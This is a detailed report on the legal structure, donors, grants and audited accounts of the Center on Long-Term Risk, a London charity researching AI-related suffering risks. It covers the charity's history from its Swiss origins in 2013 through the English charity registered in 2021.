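# Who funds and governs the Center on Long-Term Risk

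## The legal bodies behind the name, from 2013 to today

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a charity in London that studies how advanced artificial intelligence could cause extreme suffering on a vast scale, and how people might prevent it. CLR calls such outcomes s-risks, short for risks of astronomical suffering. It employs researchers, makes grants to outside researchers through its CLR Fund, and runs fellowships and events for people who want to enter the field. It currently focuses on harmful propensities in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them, according to its *About us* page.

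The organization started in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) and took its present name in March 2020. For most of its first eight years, Swiss bodies, first two associations and then a foundation, held its money and were responsible for the organization. The English charity dates from 2021, so the English charity register has no CLR accounts for earlier years. Most of the older records are on the website of a foundation that has since closed.

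### Two Swiss associations, 2013 to 2015

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page, which CLR last updated in October 2026, FRI had no expenses in 2013 because volunteers did all the work, and it spent 28,422 US dollars in 2014. CLR does not name the body that paid the 2014 expenses on that page.

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), the Basel charity that later took FRI in, published the figures of its two predecessors, GBS Switzerland and Effective Altruism Switzerland (EACH), on its transparency page. Both predecessors were *Vereine*, the Swiss form of members' association. In 2014 the two allocated 29,204 Swiss francs (CHF) of their donations to research, nearly all of it through GBS Switzerland, which worked with FRI. That is close to FRI's dollar figure, but it counts donations allocated rather than money spent, and the research it paid for also appeared on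 a separate GBS Switzerland blog.

The record for 2015 is firmer. FRI cost CHF 72,261 that year, of which GBS Switzerland paid CHF 64,039 and EACH paid CHF 8,222. FRI accounted for 6.5 percent of the Swiss group's spending, while almost two-thirds went to grants.

Two associations shared the cost for tax reasons. EACH obtained tax-deductible status shortly before GBS Switzerland did, so some major early donors gave to EACH, which then hired some of the employees. Which body held the money depended on where donors could get a deduction, both then and again after 2021.

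### A project inside a foundation, 2015 to 2021

EAF's charter dates from July 2015. GBS Switzerland transferred all its activities and funds to the new foundation that November, and EACH dissolved on 15 December. A Swiss foundation is run by a board for the purposes in its charter and has no members or owners. A public authority supervises it. EAF's supervisor is the federal authority in Bern.

The Foundational Research Institute (FRI) did exist as a legal entity. In FRI's *Annual Financial Statement 2016*, EAF described it as "a recognized club in Switzerland", but also as an EAF project whose finances EAF managed entirely. The register number, board and auditor in that document are all EAF's. FRI received CHF 565,148 in donations in 2016 and spent CHF 245,154, more than three times what it spent in 2015. Pay was the largest expense at CHF 105,020, far more than outside contractors or travel.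 FRI made no grants and ended the year with a surplus of CHF 315,703.

Most of that income reached FRI because EAF's board assigned it. EAF received CHF 877,918 in unrestricted donations (gifts not tied to a purpose) in 2016, and the board assigned CHF 438,622 of them to FRI, almost exactly half. The rest went to a fundraising project, an animal-politics project and general outreach. According to EAF, the board considered donors' preferences as well as its own view of how effective the projects were and how much more money each could use. Donors themselves earmarked only CHF 52,394 for FRI. FRI's own statement shows no restricted donations, although it gives the same total income as EAF's document (CHF 566,579, including interest and extraordinary income). The difference is probably just labelling, but someone reading only FRI's statement would not learn that any donor had earmarked a gift.

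FRI's money is harder to separate from its host's after 2016. EAF published a breakdown of its 2017 spending by project, and from 2018 it included FRI's finances in a category called "EAF core". CLR's transparency page again has project documents for 2019 to 2021, in francs, but refers readers to EAF's website for detailed financial reports.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's move to London and its new name in March 2020 did not change who was legally responsible for it. Its *Our plans for 2020* reports that the team moved its headquarters from Berlin to London during 2019, having earlier been in Basel. The document describes the group as a London-based nonprofit and names EAF as its parent organization. EAF was still in Switzerland, and as the parent it received a large grant that year from the Open Philanthropy Project, an American funder. The new name complicates searches, because CLR now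 applies it to every year since 2013, while EAF's older documents use FRI.

### The English charity

The legal break came on 7 July 2021, when the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, registered a new charity under the number 1195079. The Commission's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry lists "EAF" and "Effective Altruism Foundation" as previous names. These are former names of the English charity, which was never the same legal entity as the Swiss foundation.

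The two bodies coexisted for almost six months, and EAF continued to operate CLR until the end of 2021. On 31 December it handed over the project's physical assets (building improvements, furniture and computers), which had a carrying value of £48,611. That figure comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk's first *Annual report and financial statements*, which covers the nearly eighteen months from registration to the end of 2022. This period overlaps with EAF's 2021 accounts, so adding the two sets of accounts together could count some money twice.

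The new body is a charitable incorporated organisation (CIO), a legal form that only charities can take. Like a company, a CIO is a legal person, so it can own property, employ staff and sign contracts in its own name. Its trustees, the unpaid board members who run it, are generally not personally liable for what it does. According to the Charity Commission's *Constitution of a Charitable Incorporated Organisation* (2023), a CIO does not register with Companies House, the company registry, and draws up its accounts under charity law. CLR is a "foundation" CIO, meaning the trustees are its only members, so no wider membership can vote them out or block a change of course.

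The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Constitution* (2021) gives the charity power to do anything that furthers its purposes, including borrowing against its property, buying and selling land, hiring staff and investing. It also sets limits:

- CLR may not distribute profits to its members.
- Amending the constitution, merging or closing down takes either a 75 percent majority at a general meeting or the written agreement of every member.
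- The Charity Commission must consent in advance to any change of purposes.
- If CLR closes, whatever remains after its debts must go to the same or similar charitable purposes.

The purposes are broad. The first is to advance education about emerging technologies such as AI, through research, grants, events and coaching. The second is any other exclusively charitable purpose that the trustees choose. Neither mentions suffering. The focus on s-risks is a policy of the trustees, and it seems they could change it considerably without amending the constitution. EAF's charter was closer to the mission that donors had in mind, since it committed the foundation to improving the lives of sentient beings and named the reduction of animal suffering. However, the founder had reserved a right to change that purpose.

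The main gain for outsiders was that CLR now had separate accounts. EAF had also published audited accounts, but they covered the whole foundation, and the older audit reports were in German. A Swiss foundation files its annual report with its supervisor and largely decides what to make public. An English CIO, by contrast, must send its accounts to the Charity Commission every year, whatever its income, according to the government's guidance *Charity types*. Anyone can download CLR's accounts from the register, which also lists its trustees and the date each filing arrived.

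CLR submits its accounts near the end of the ten months its constitution allows after each financial year. The Commission received the accounts for 2022 and 2024 on 31 October of the following year, the last permitted day, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2023) one day before the deadline.

### Gifts through EAF after 2021, and EAF's closure

After CLR became independent, EAF and its sister charities, a registered association in Berlin and a corporation in the United States, continued to collect donations for CLR. Operating CLR was EAF's largest activity in 2021, and supporting it was EAF's largest program in 2022.

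The reason was again tax, since countries commonly give relief on a donation only if their own tax authority recognizes the recipient. A German taxpayer with a marginal rate of 42 percent who gives €1,000 to a recognized German charity saves €420 in tax, but saves nothing by giving directly to an unrecognized foreign charity. The Effective Altruism Foundation's German sister had the necessary exemption. The Swiss foundation had one in Basel, and the Effective Altruism Foundation's *ANBI Information* page shows that it also held the Dutch status for public-benefit bodies. CLR can use Gift Aid, the British scheme under which a charity reclaims tax on gifts from UK taxpayers, but that doesn't help a donor in Zurich or Berlin.

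A gift made this way belonged to the EAF charity that received it until that charity paid it out, and some of the money never appeared in CLR's accounts. Between July 2021 and December 2022, the English charity made no grants from the CLR Fund, while EAF Switzerland made nine on CLR's recommendation, totalling US$304,350. CLR advised the EAF charities on such grants but never funded them, so its accounts for these years understate the grantmaking it advised on.

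EAF then wound itself up. Its closing notice dates the start of formal liquidation to 16 December 2024 and names as liquidator Daniel Kestenholz, who had briefly been one of CLR's first trustees. Other pages give 2025 as the end. The two dates are compatible because, under Swiss practice, a foundation in liquidation still exists, but only to pay its debts, collect what it is owed and distribute the rest, as Basel's commercial register office explains in *Auflösung, Liquidation und Löschung juristischer Personen* (Handelsregisteramt Basel-Stadt, 2024). EAF's farewell statement describes the whole family of charities as inactive as of 2025 and asks supporters to back CLR instead. EAF gave no reason for closing, though its largest program had by then become a separate charity.

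Public records only partly show what happened to the money EAF Switzerland still held for CLR. In the 2024 edition of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements*, the trustees wrote that EAF Switzerland had transferred both restricted and unrestricted donations to CLR to support its work, but they gave no amount. CLR may spend restricted donations only on the purpose their donors set. Its restricted income from all sources in 2024 was £136,949, so EAF's restricted transfer cannot have been larger than that if CLR booked it that year. There is no useful upper limit for the unrestricted part. EAF's published financial reports stop at 2022, two years before the liquidation began. The missing figure is most likely to be in the liquidation accounts and, if some of the money arrived later, in CLR's accounts for 2025, which fell due at the end of October 2026.

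The table shows which legal body to look up for each period. Readers need both of the last two rows for a full picture of 2022 to 2024.

| Period | Responsible body | Currency | Where the accounts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2013 | Volunteers; no spending | None | No accounts; a note on CLR's transparency page |
| 2014 | Not named by CLR; GBS Switzerland and EACH paid for related research | US dollars (CLR's total), Swiss francs (the associations) | CLR's transparency page; EAF's website |
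| 2015 | GBS Switzerland and EACH | Swiss francs | EAF's website |
| 2016 to 2017 | EAF, with FRI as a project | Swiss francs | EAF's website; separate FRI statement for 2016 |
| 2018 to 2021 | EAF, with CLR inside "EAF core" | Swiss francs | EAF's website; project documents from 2019 on CLR's transparency page |
| From 7 July 2021 | CLR, charity no. 1195079 (operations from the end of 2021) | Pounds sterling | Charity Commission register |
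| 2022 to 2024, gifts collected abroad | EAF in Switzerland, Germany and the United States | Swiss francs for the Swiss foundation | EAF's website, for the Swiss foundation and only up to 2022 |

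## Tracing who has paid

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) names its main donors but does not publish how much each has given. Its transparency page lists individual donors and four institutions: Macroscopic Ventures, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Community Foundation Ireland. The amounts are scattered across the donors' announcements, CLR's yearly reviews and its accounts. They are clearest for 2021, when awards from Macroscopic and through SFF came to about $2.46 million, a third more than CLR's budget that year.

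### Individual donors

Most of FRI's income in 2016 came from general gifts to EAF that EAF's board had assigned to FRI, so even a full list of EAF's donors would not show who wanted to fund work on s-risks. EAF also ran Raising for Effective Giving, which asked professional poker players to donate part of their winnings, and some of that money may have reached FRI. Readers can check EAF's annual reports for that money and for large single gifts.

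CLR still asks the public for donations. Its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* gives a December 2020 goal of $550,000, enough to bring reserves up to twelve months of spending, and a stretch goal of $1.5 million. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) gives a goal of $400,000 for 2026, partly to hire researchers and a community coordinator. These are targets, so they should not be counted as money donors gave.

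### Macroscopic Ventures

Macroscopic Ventures is a nonprofit in Basel that makes grants and investments. It began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), became Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and later took its present name, so a search under any one name finds only part of its record. It funds work on AI governance, cooperation between AI systems, AI welfare, animal welfare, and the danger from fanatical or malevolent people in power. Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures*, a profile on a nonprofit jobs site, describes a team of 14 that deploys up to $100 million a year in grants and investments. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, a wiki entry on an effective altruism discussion site, puts its 2025 grants alone at around $30 million. Its staff choose the grants, and in 2021 they took advice from CLR's staff on some grants.

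CERR began supporting CLR in late 2020, when it committed to pay roughly its "fair share" of CLR's costs. CLR gave no figure for that share but said the money would not cover all its expenses. It calculated that CERR's commitments lengthened its runway (how long it could keep spending at the planned rate) from about 6.5 months to 7.3. On a 2021 budget of $1,830,000, the extra 0.8 months comes to only about $120,000.

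CERR then gave far more than that. CLR put CERR's grants to it in 2021 at around $1,240,000, just over two-thirds of the year's budget. CERR's share of the year's actual costs may have been different, because CLR may have spent less than it budgeted and could have kept some of the money for 2022. CERR also still owed CLR about CHF 270,000 in early December. In its review of the year, CLR described its finances as good, mainly thanks to CERR, and warned that without continued support it might face serious difficulties in keeping its operations at their current level. This warning is better evidence of dependence than the percentage, because CLR's leaders knew what other money they could expect.

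The dependence ran one way. The EA Forum wiki's edit history preserves four estimates of the nonprofit's assets:

| Date | Reported assets |
|---|---|
| Late 2020 | About $45 million |
| Late May 2021 | About $350 million, mostly illiquid |
| September 2021 | About $550 million, mostly illiquid |
| July 2022 | About $200 million |

The year's grants to CLR came to less than 0.25% of CERR's assets, based on the September 2021 estimate. Volunteer editors compiled these rough estimates, citing a CLR post for the first figure and listing CERR's own transparency page among their sources. Most of the 2021 total was illiquid, meaning CERR could not quickly have turned it into cash.

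In February 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that most of this wealth came from FTT, a token issued by the crypto exchange FTX. The Journal cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to a summary by the news site CryptoPotato. The origin of the tokens has firmer support. Ruairi Donnelly, a co-founder of the foundation and an early FTX employee, converted $562,000 of salary into about 11.2 million FTT at five cents each, before public trading began at $1. Coinlive's summary of the Journal's story attributes this to Donnelly's lawyer. Citing the foundation's financial statements, it adds that FTX then gave the tokens to the foundation as a grant at Donnelly's request. CriptoFácil's *Executivo da FTX gerou milhões para sua fundação usando token FTT* reports the lawyer's statement that the tokens had belonged to Donnelly, not FTX. CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec's charity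 seeks to claw back $30M in funds* reports that about $30 million of the foundation's money was still locked on the bankrupt exchange at the time. None of these reports traces a particular grant to CLR back to FTX.

Macroscopic, a nonprofit, also invested in the first two funding rounds of Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. According to the EA Forum wiki, Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who funds most SFF grants, led the $124 million first round and took part in the $580 million second round, which FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried led. So the two largest donors with confirmed figures were both early investors in a company that builds the technology whose risks CLR studies. These entries do not give the size of Macroscopic's stake or show whether it still holds the shares.

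For Macroscopic's grants after 2021, the place to look is the related-party notes in CLR's accounts.

### How SFF turns judgments into a grant

SFF mostly advises on other people's money. It runs a procedure called the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", in which a group of evaluators, called recommenders, works out how a funder should divide a sum among applicants. It works roughly like this:

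1. Organizations apply, and the funder chooses the recommenders. There were six in each of the 2021 and 2023 rounds that favored CLR, and twelve in 2025.
2. Each recommender enters a curve for each applicant. The curve sets how much good the first dollar would do, how much money the applicant could use before more became worthless, and how fast the value falls in between.
3. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
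4. The funder enters a similar curve for each recommender, which determines how much money that person gets to direct.
5. The software gives the recommenders simulated turns. On each turn, a recommender assigns $1,000 to the applicant whose next dollar would do the most good according to that recommender's own curve. The software then updates the curves and moves on.
6. The funder can adjust the totals. SFF publishes them as recommendations, and the funder pays the charity named to receive the money.

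In the simplest case, the curve is a straight line. If the first dollar has value *v* and money stops being useful at *M* dollars, then after *x* dollars the next dollar is worth *v*(1 − *x*/*M*). Suppose a recommender gives CLR a *v* of 10 and an *M* of $1 million. Once recommenders have assigned CLR $500,000, its next dollar is worth 5, and this recommender will prefer any applicant whose next dollar is worth more. Money assigned by other recommenders also counts toward *x*, so an applicant already funded generously by one recommender gets little from the rest.

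Nobody votes on the final list, and one enthusiastic recommender can be enough to get a project funded. SFF says the design favors projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. A large award to CLR is therefore weak evidence of what the recommenders as a group thought of it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, whom CLR had hired as a researcher in 2020, was one of SFF's named recommenders for 2023. In the 2021 round, recommenders had to declare conflicts of interest and could not direct money to an organization where they had one, although other recommenders could. SFF's 2023 announcement does not break CLR's award down by recommender, so it doesn't show whose recommendations led to the award.

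### SFF's grants to CLR

CLR appears in three of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) tables. *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists Tallinn as the source of $1,218,000 in general support for CLR, the second-largest amount in the round. Effective Altruism Foundation, Inc., EAF's American sister organization, was to receive the money.

The next award was slightly larger, at $1,327,000, and was to go to CLR directly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists two funders for the round, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI and other technologies. Tallinn probably paid for CLR's grant, but the table does not match funders to grants. In a post of 30 April, *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs*, Austin (2023) wrote that SFF had "just announced" the results.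 An entry elsewhere for about $1.3 million is dated January 2023, but it is almost certainly this grant, dated to the start of the half-year.

By 2025 the amount had dropped to $200,000, out of $34.33 million recommended in the round, with Tallinn as the only funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) divides the evaluators into a main track and two specialized ones, on freedom and on fairness. CLR got $83,000 from the freedom track and nothing from the other two. The remaining $117,000 came from a "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated evaluator that uses the average of everyone's curves. Either several people rated CLR moderately well, or one or two rated it highly enough to pull up the average.

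A tight budget doesn't seem to explain the drop. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists the additional grants its recommenders would have made, in a simulation, with another $5 million or $15 million, and CLR is not on the list. The list omits amounts that are both under $100,000 and under a tenth of the applicant's request, so extra money would have brought CLR little or nothing. CLR may also have asked for less than before.

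All three figures are recommendations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) warns in each announcement that some grants may fall through for practical reasons and that funders may depart from the results. There is some evidence that the 2021 grant was paid. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives the total "distributed" in that round as $9.609 million, which is exactly the sum of the table. Either every grant went through in full or SFF added up its own recommendations. The 2025 grant was still awaiting payment when SFF announced it.

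SFF's index lists twelve rounds between 2019 and 2025, so CLR may have received more than these three grants. CLR does not seem to be among the grantees of the main 2024 round. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a separate organization easily confused with CLR because of its name, received more than $1 million in that round and another $565,000 in 2025.

### How one grant becomes two

Even a careful reader can overstate CLR's income, as the 2021 grant shows. SFF planned to distribute the round's money at the end of November 2021, according to *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021). In early December, CLR estimated its net assets at about CHF 2.07 million, including about CHF 1.2 million that SFF had promised but not yet paid. Without that and the sum CERR owed it, CLR had CHF 602,000.

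The $1,218,000 reported by SFF and the CHF 1.2 million reported by CLR are very likely the same grant, so adding them would count it twice, for a total of about $2.5 million. The figures don't match exactly, because SFF's amount comes to CHF 1.12 million at the exchange rate CLR used. CLR may have copied the dollar figure into a list in francs, or it may have included another pledge from SFF.

The same money could appear twice more. The American charity would record a gift from Tallinn when it received the money, and CLR would record income from the American charity once that charity passed the money on. If that happened in 2022, the English charity's first accounts would show the income in pounds, with EAF rather than Tallinn as the immediate source. Following each award from the funder to its final recipient and entering it once, under the year of the award, avoids double counting.

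The CHF 270,000 that CERR owed in December 2021 may well be part of the $1,240,000 that CLR reported for the year, so adding the two could also count the same money twice.

### The other institutions

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives away money that comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its staff investigate possible grantees and recommend grants. Its grants database should list the amount and date of its large grant to EAF, but readers need to search for EAF as well as CLR.

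EAF's team also worked with Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy in about 2019 on guidelines for discussing the long-term future in public, including how to present pessimistic views of it. In 2021, after talking to Open Philanthropy's staff, CLR extended its commitment to those guidelines until at least the end of 2022. Any published reasoning for the grant might show whether the guidelines played a part in it.

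CLR lists Community Foundation Ireland as a supporter, but one of the foundation's donors may have chosen CLR. Community foundations commonly hold funds for private donors and companies and make grants on their advice. CLR does not name an original donor or give an amount or date for the support.

The Center on Long-Term Risk says two more institutions, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute, gave grants for its work on spitefulness in AI. The researchers tested, among other things, whether training a model on zero-sum games makes it spiteful in other settings. CLR did not publish the grant amounts.

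CLR's funding may be less diverse than these grants make it look. Macroscopic committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation in 2021, and SFF recommended $175,000 from Tallinn for the Foresight Institute in 2025. Some of the project money may therefore have come indirectly from CLR's two main funders, although the 2025 grant to Foresight could have come too late to pay for this work.

### Confirmed grants and missing years

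| Year | Funder | Amount | Receiving body | What the record establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Macroscopic (then CERR) | About $1,240,000 | CLR, then part of EAF | CLR's own total for the year; some money was still owed in December |
| 2021, second half | Tallinn, through SFF | $1,218,000 | Effective Altruism Foundation, Inc. | Recommended; CLR listed about CHF 1.2 million from SFF as promised |
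| 2023, first half | Tallinn or the Future of Life Institute, through SFF | $1,327,000 | CLR | Recommended |
| 2025 | Tallinn, through SFF | $200,000 | CLR | Recommended; payment pending at the announcement |
| By 2025 | Cooperative AI Foundation and Foresight Institute | Not published by CLR | CLR | CLR reports the support |

No institutional grant from before 2021, or from 2022 or 2024, has a confirmed amount. The unconfirmed amounts from before 2021 include Open Philanthropy's grant to EAF and whatever CERR paid in 2020. SFF held two rounds in 2022, and their tables need checking. The 2023 and 2025 entries cover only SFF, and Macroscopic's support could considerably change the totals for those years. SFF said its 2026 results were due over the fall, with $20 million to $40 million to distribute across all its rounds.

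## Reading the budgets and accounts

From its registration in July 2021 to the end of 2024, the English charity took in £8.73 million, spent £6.08 million and had £2.64 million left. Those totals come from its three sets of audited accounts, which are the best evidence of what CLR received and spent. Its budgets show only what it planned, while its fundraising posts show how much it hoped to raise and sometimes how worried it was.

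### Budgets, fundraising posts and accounts

CLR has usually published its budgets in two versions. Its *Budget* for 2022 explains that the "simple" version includes costs that EAF expected to pay on CLR's behalf, while the "full" version covers only the English charity's own income and costs. The full version is therefore the one to compare with the accounts.

Totals from different years are not always comparable, because only some include depreciation, the share of a long-lived item's cost that an organization charges to each year. The simple version of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Budget* for 2024 lists total expenses of £2,263,719 in its "median" column and £2,969,798 in its "budgeted" column, both including about £157,500 of depreciation. The £1,496,017 total in the *2025 Budget* excludes depreciation. Without depreciation, the 2024 totals are about £2.11 million and £2.81 million.

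CLR's unrestricted spending in 2024 was £2,218,273, only 2 percent below the median plan, but this was because savings on staff had covered an overrun on the office. Staff cost £856,649, 28 percent less than in the median column of the full version of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Budget* for that year. Rent and maintenance cost £602,134, compared with £324,414 for the office in the simple version.

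Fundraising posts are more up to date than accounts, but nobody audits them. The sums in them depend on how much CLR wants to grow, so an appeal does not necessarily mean the charity is short of money. For example, Jesse Clifton, then CLR's executive director, asked for $770,000 to meet the target budget for 2024, just after a year in which CLR had taken in £1 million more than it spent.

The accounting firm Buzzacott audited all three sets of accounts and concluded that they give a true and fair view of CLR's finances. Its opinion covers the financial statements and their notes. The auditors read the trustees' report for inconsistencies but give no assurance on it.

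The PDFs on the Charity Commission's register are more reliable than the text copies on other websites, which are machine-made and contain misread characters. Each year's own accounts are also a safer source for that year's figures than later accounts. The 2024 accounts give senior managers' total pay for 2023 as £296,844, but the 2023 accounts give £264,068 for 2023 and £296,844 for the period before. One page of the 2023 accounts carries the name and number of a limited company, probably left over from a template, although CLR is not a limited company. These errors do not affect the totals below.

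| Period | Income | Spending | Surplus or deficit | Funds at the end | Received from related parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July 2021 to 31 December 2022 | £3,375,081 | £1,720,947 | £1,654,134 | £1,654,134 | £2,731,439 (81% of income) |
| 2023 | £3,043,328 | £2,007,736 | £1,035,592 | £2,689,726 | £1,631,234 (54%) |
| 2024 | £2,310,362 | £2,355,759 | −£45,397 | £2,644,329 | £471,584 (20%) |

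The accounts for 2025 are the next ones to check.

### A first period of almost eighteen months

The Charity Commission's *Financial history* labels each column only with the date the period ended, so readers can mistake the first period, which was longer than a year, for an ordinary year. CLR's average monthly income rose by about a third in 2023, although its total income was 10 percent lower than in that longer period.

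EAF was still running CLR until the end of 2021, so most of the English charity's costs in this period probably fell in 2022. The trustees seem to have assumed the same. In the first accounts, the Center on Long-Term Risk put three months of operating expenses, "based on spending in 2022", at about £430,000, a quarter of the spending for the whole period. The £1.72 million spent is therefore close to one year's running costs, and scaling it down to twelve months would understate CLR's annual costs.

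CLR's reported spending leaves out most of a large purchase. CLR paid £607,975 for fixed assets in the period, nearly all of it for improvements to its London office. Depreciation spreads this cost over the years the assets are used, so most of the money left the bank before it was counted as spending.

### What the money buys

CLR spends most of its money on staff and office space. In 2023, staff cost £937,419, or 47 percent of all spending, and rent and maintenance cost £441,025, or 22 percent. Travel and accommodation cost £60,296 and software £55,289. CLR spent only £34,004 on grants and scholarships that year, but this rose to £137,486 in 2024.

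Another £290,517 of the 2023 spending was depreciation, and nearly half of that came from the decision to leave the office. CLR normally spreads the cost of building improvements over four years. Once it had given notice to leave at the end of 2024, the improvements would be worth nothing to it after that, so it had to write them off sooner. In 2023 it charged the usual £140,015 and a further £139,717 as an impairment, an extra reduction in an asset's recorded value. In 2024 it charged £117,105 and another impairment of £139,717, which brought the value to zero. These charges took no cash in either year because CLR had already paid for the work.

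In its 2023 accounts, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) forecast no other significant expense from moving out, but a year later it set aside £115,000 for dilapidations, the repairs a tenant owes a landlord at the end of a lease. Rent and maintenance, dilapidations, and the write-off of improvements and furniture came to about £994,000 in 2024, more than CLR spent on staff.

This explains how CLR could report a deficit of £45,397 in 2024 while its bank balance grew by £449,889, to £2,520,823. Depreciation reduced the result without using cash, and the dilapidations money was still in the bank at year-end. For the same reason, the 2024 figures are a poor guide to CLR's normal costs. For 2025, CLR planned to spend £153,365 on office, rent and utilities, about a quarter of what rent and maintenance had cost the year before.

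### Donations that appear as grants

The 2023 accounts divide the year's gifts into £8,904 of donations, £2,207 of Gift Aid and £3,020,753 of grants. The small donations figure does not necessarily mean that individuals gave CLR almost nothing.

However, the Gift Aid figures suggest that the donations line in both periods consists almost entirely of direct gifts from UK taxpayers. A charity can reclaim 25 pence for every pound a UK taxpayer gives, so £2,207 corresponds to gifts of £8,828, or 99 percent of the donations line. The first accounts show the same pattern, with £4,693 of Gift Aid on £18,774 of donations.

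Other individuals gave through EAF's charities. In its appeal for 2023, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) directed donors in the United States and Britain who wanted tax relief to the Giving What We Can platform. When a charity collects such gifts and passes them on, CLR may well record the payment as a grant. The accounts do not show how much of the £3 million began as individual gifts, so readers cannot tell from them how much CLR depends on institutions.

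Direct donations jumped to £172,252 in 2024, with no separate line for Gift Aid. The accounts do not explain the increase, and neither does the Charity Commission's online summary, which combines donations and grants in a single figure of £2.27 million. Some donors may have started giving directly as EAF closed, or one person may have made a large gift.

### Money from related parties

CLR's accounts do not name its donors, but they give a total for donations and grants from related parties, meaning people or bodies close enough to the charity's control that it must disclose its dealings with them. The 2024 total was £462,582 in unrestricted and £9,002 in restricted money.

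A shrinking total does not fully explain the fall from 81 percent of income to 20 percent, because income from everyone else rose from about £644,000 in the first period to £1.41 million in 2023 and £1.84 million in 2024. On the face of it, CLR went from relying on insiders to raising most of its money from outsiders.

That may overstate the change. A donor can stop being a related party when a trustee leaves the board, even if the donor gives as much as before. The totals alone don't show whether this happened or support actually broadened.

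### How promises lengthen runway

The length of CLR's runway depends heavily on which money it counts as available.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* estimated net assets in early December 2021 at CHF 2,073,000 and planned spending at CHF 236,000 a month:

2,073,000 ÷ 236,000 ≈ 8.8 months

But most of those assets were receivables, the unpaid pledges from SFF and Macroscopic. Without them, CLR had only the CHF 602,000 given in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's Annual Report 2021*, the EA Forum version of the review:

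602,000 ÷ 236,000 ≈ 2.6 months

Both calculations are correct. The longer runway assumes that the two funders keep their promises, and the shorter one is how long CLR could have lasted if neither had paid. The gap of more than six months matters more than either figure to a reader interested in CLR's dependence on funders.

Including restricted money would also overstate the runway, since CLR cannot use it for salaries or rent. The review lists CHF 597,000 for the CLR Fund on a separate line, which suggests that the runway calculation excludes it. If the net assets did include the fund, subtracting both it and the receivables would have left almost nothing for running costs.

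Readers can make a stricter estimate from the audited accounts by subtracting liabilities and restricted funds from cash in the bank. At the end of 2022, that left about £688,000, or 4.8 months of spending at that year's rate. The accounts reported total funds of £1.65 million then, but more than a third of that was tied up in the office and equipment.

### The 2022 shortfall and the 2023 surplus

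This helps to explain why the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reported a funding shortfall in December 2022, even though its audited accounts show a surplus of £1,654,134 for the period ending that month and another of £1,035,592 for 2023. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* described the shortfall as short-term and "due to recent events". To extend its runway to six months, CLR had cut its original 2023 budget by 30 percent and made other savings, including voluntary pay cuts by staff.

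The post does not say what the recent events were. The most likely candidate is FTX's bankruptcy a month earlier, given Macroscopic's reported ties to the exchange.

The appeal had three goals:

| Goal | Amount sought | Runway | Other purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | $750,000 | 9 months | Time to seek a large institutional grant in the first half of 2023 |
| Main | $2,170,000 | 12 months | Reverse some of the budget cuts |
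| Stretch | $3,180,000 | 15 months | Allow a small increase in team size |

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Budget* for 2023 allowed £718,366 for gross salaries, down from the £1,068,070 planned for 2022. Planned employer pension contributions fell from £79,572 to £5,874, and the travel budget fell from £68,200 to £12,500.

CLR budgeted for £1,900,000 in unrestricted donations and grants in 2023 but received £2,991,074. The difference of £1.09 million is slightly more than the whole surplus for the year. Staff costs were 16 percent over budget, so savings on pay do not explain the surplus.

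A large part of the extra money was probably the $1,327,000 award that SFF recommended in the first half of 2023, worth about £1.06 million at $1.25 to the pound. The amount fits, and CLR had said it would seek a large institutional grant in those months. The accounts do not name SFF or any other donor, so they are not enough to confirm this. They do show that related parties gave another £1.63 million that year, so CLR's existing backers were still giving.

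The shortfall was probably real when CLR reported it. The post was a forecast, written when CLR had little spare cash and did not know what its funders would do, while the accounts record what happened afterward. The surplus is therefore compatible with the warning, which is not evidence that 2023 was a poor year for income.

### How much CLR keeps in reserve

Under its policy, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) must always hold at least three months of operating expenses in its own bank accounts. It must also have at least six months of expenses in total, including receivables, committed funding and money that other charities hold for it. In its 2023 accounts, CLR said it aimed to raise the six-month minimum to twelve months over time.

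The 2023 accounts give inconsistent amounts for these targets. The trustees put three months at about £532,000, so six months should be £1,064,000 and twelve months £2,128,000, but their figures were £1,410,000 and £2,820,000, about a third more.

The trustees said both targets came from the 2024 budget. CLR seems to have calculated the short target from the budget's median plan and the long target from its higher plan. Without depreciation, three months of the median plan comes to about £527,000, and twelve months of the higher plan comes to about £2,812,000. Each is within about 1 percent of the trustees' figure.

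The mismatch affects how financially secure CLR looked. At the end of 2023 it had £1,897,655 in the bank after subtracting liabilities and restricted funds. That was enough for nearly eleven months of the median plan but only about eight months of the higher one. The trustees wrote that the balance exceeded both their six-month minimum and their twelve-month target, but it exceeded only the minimum.

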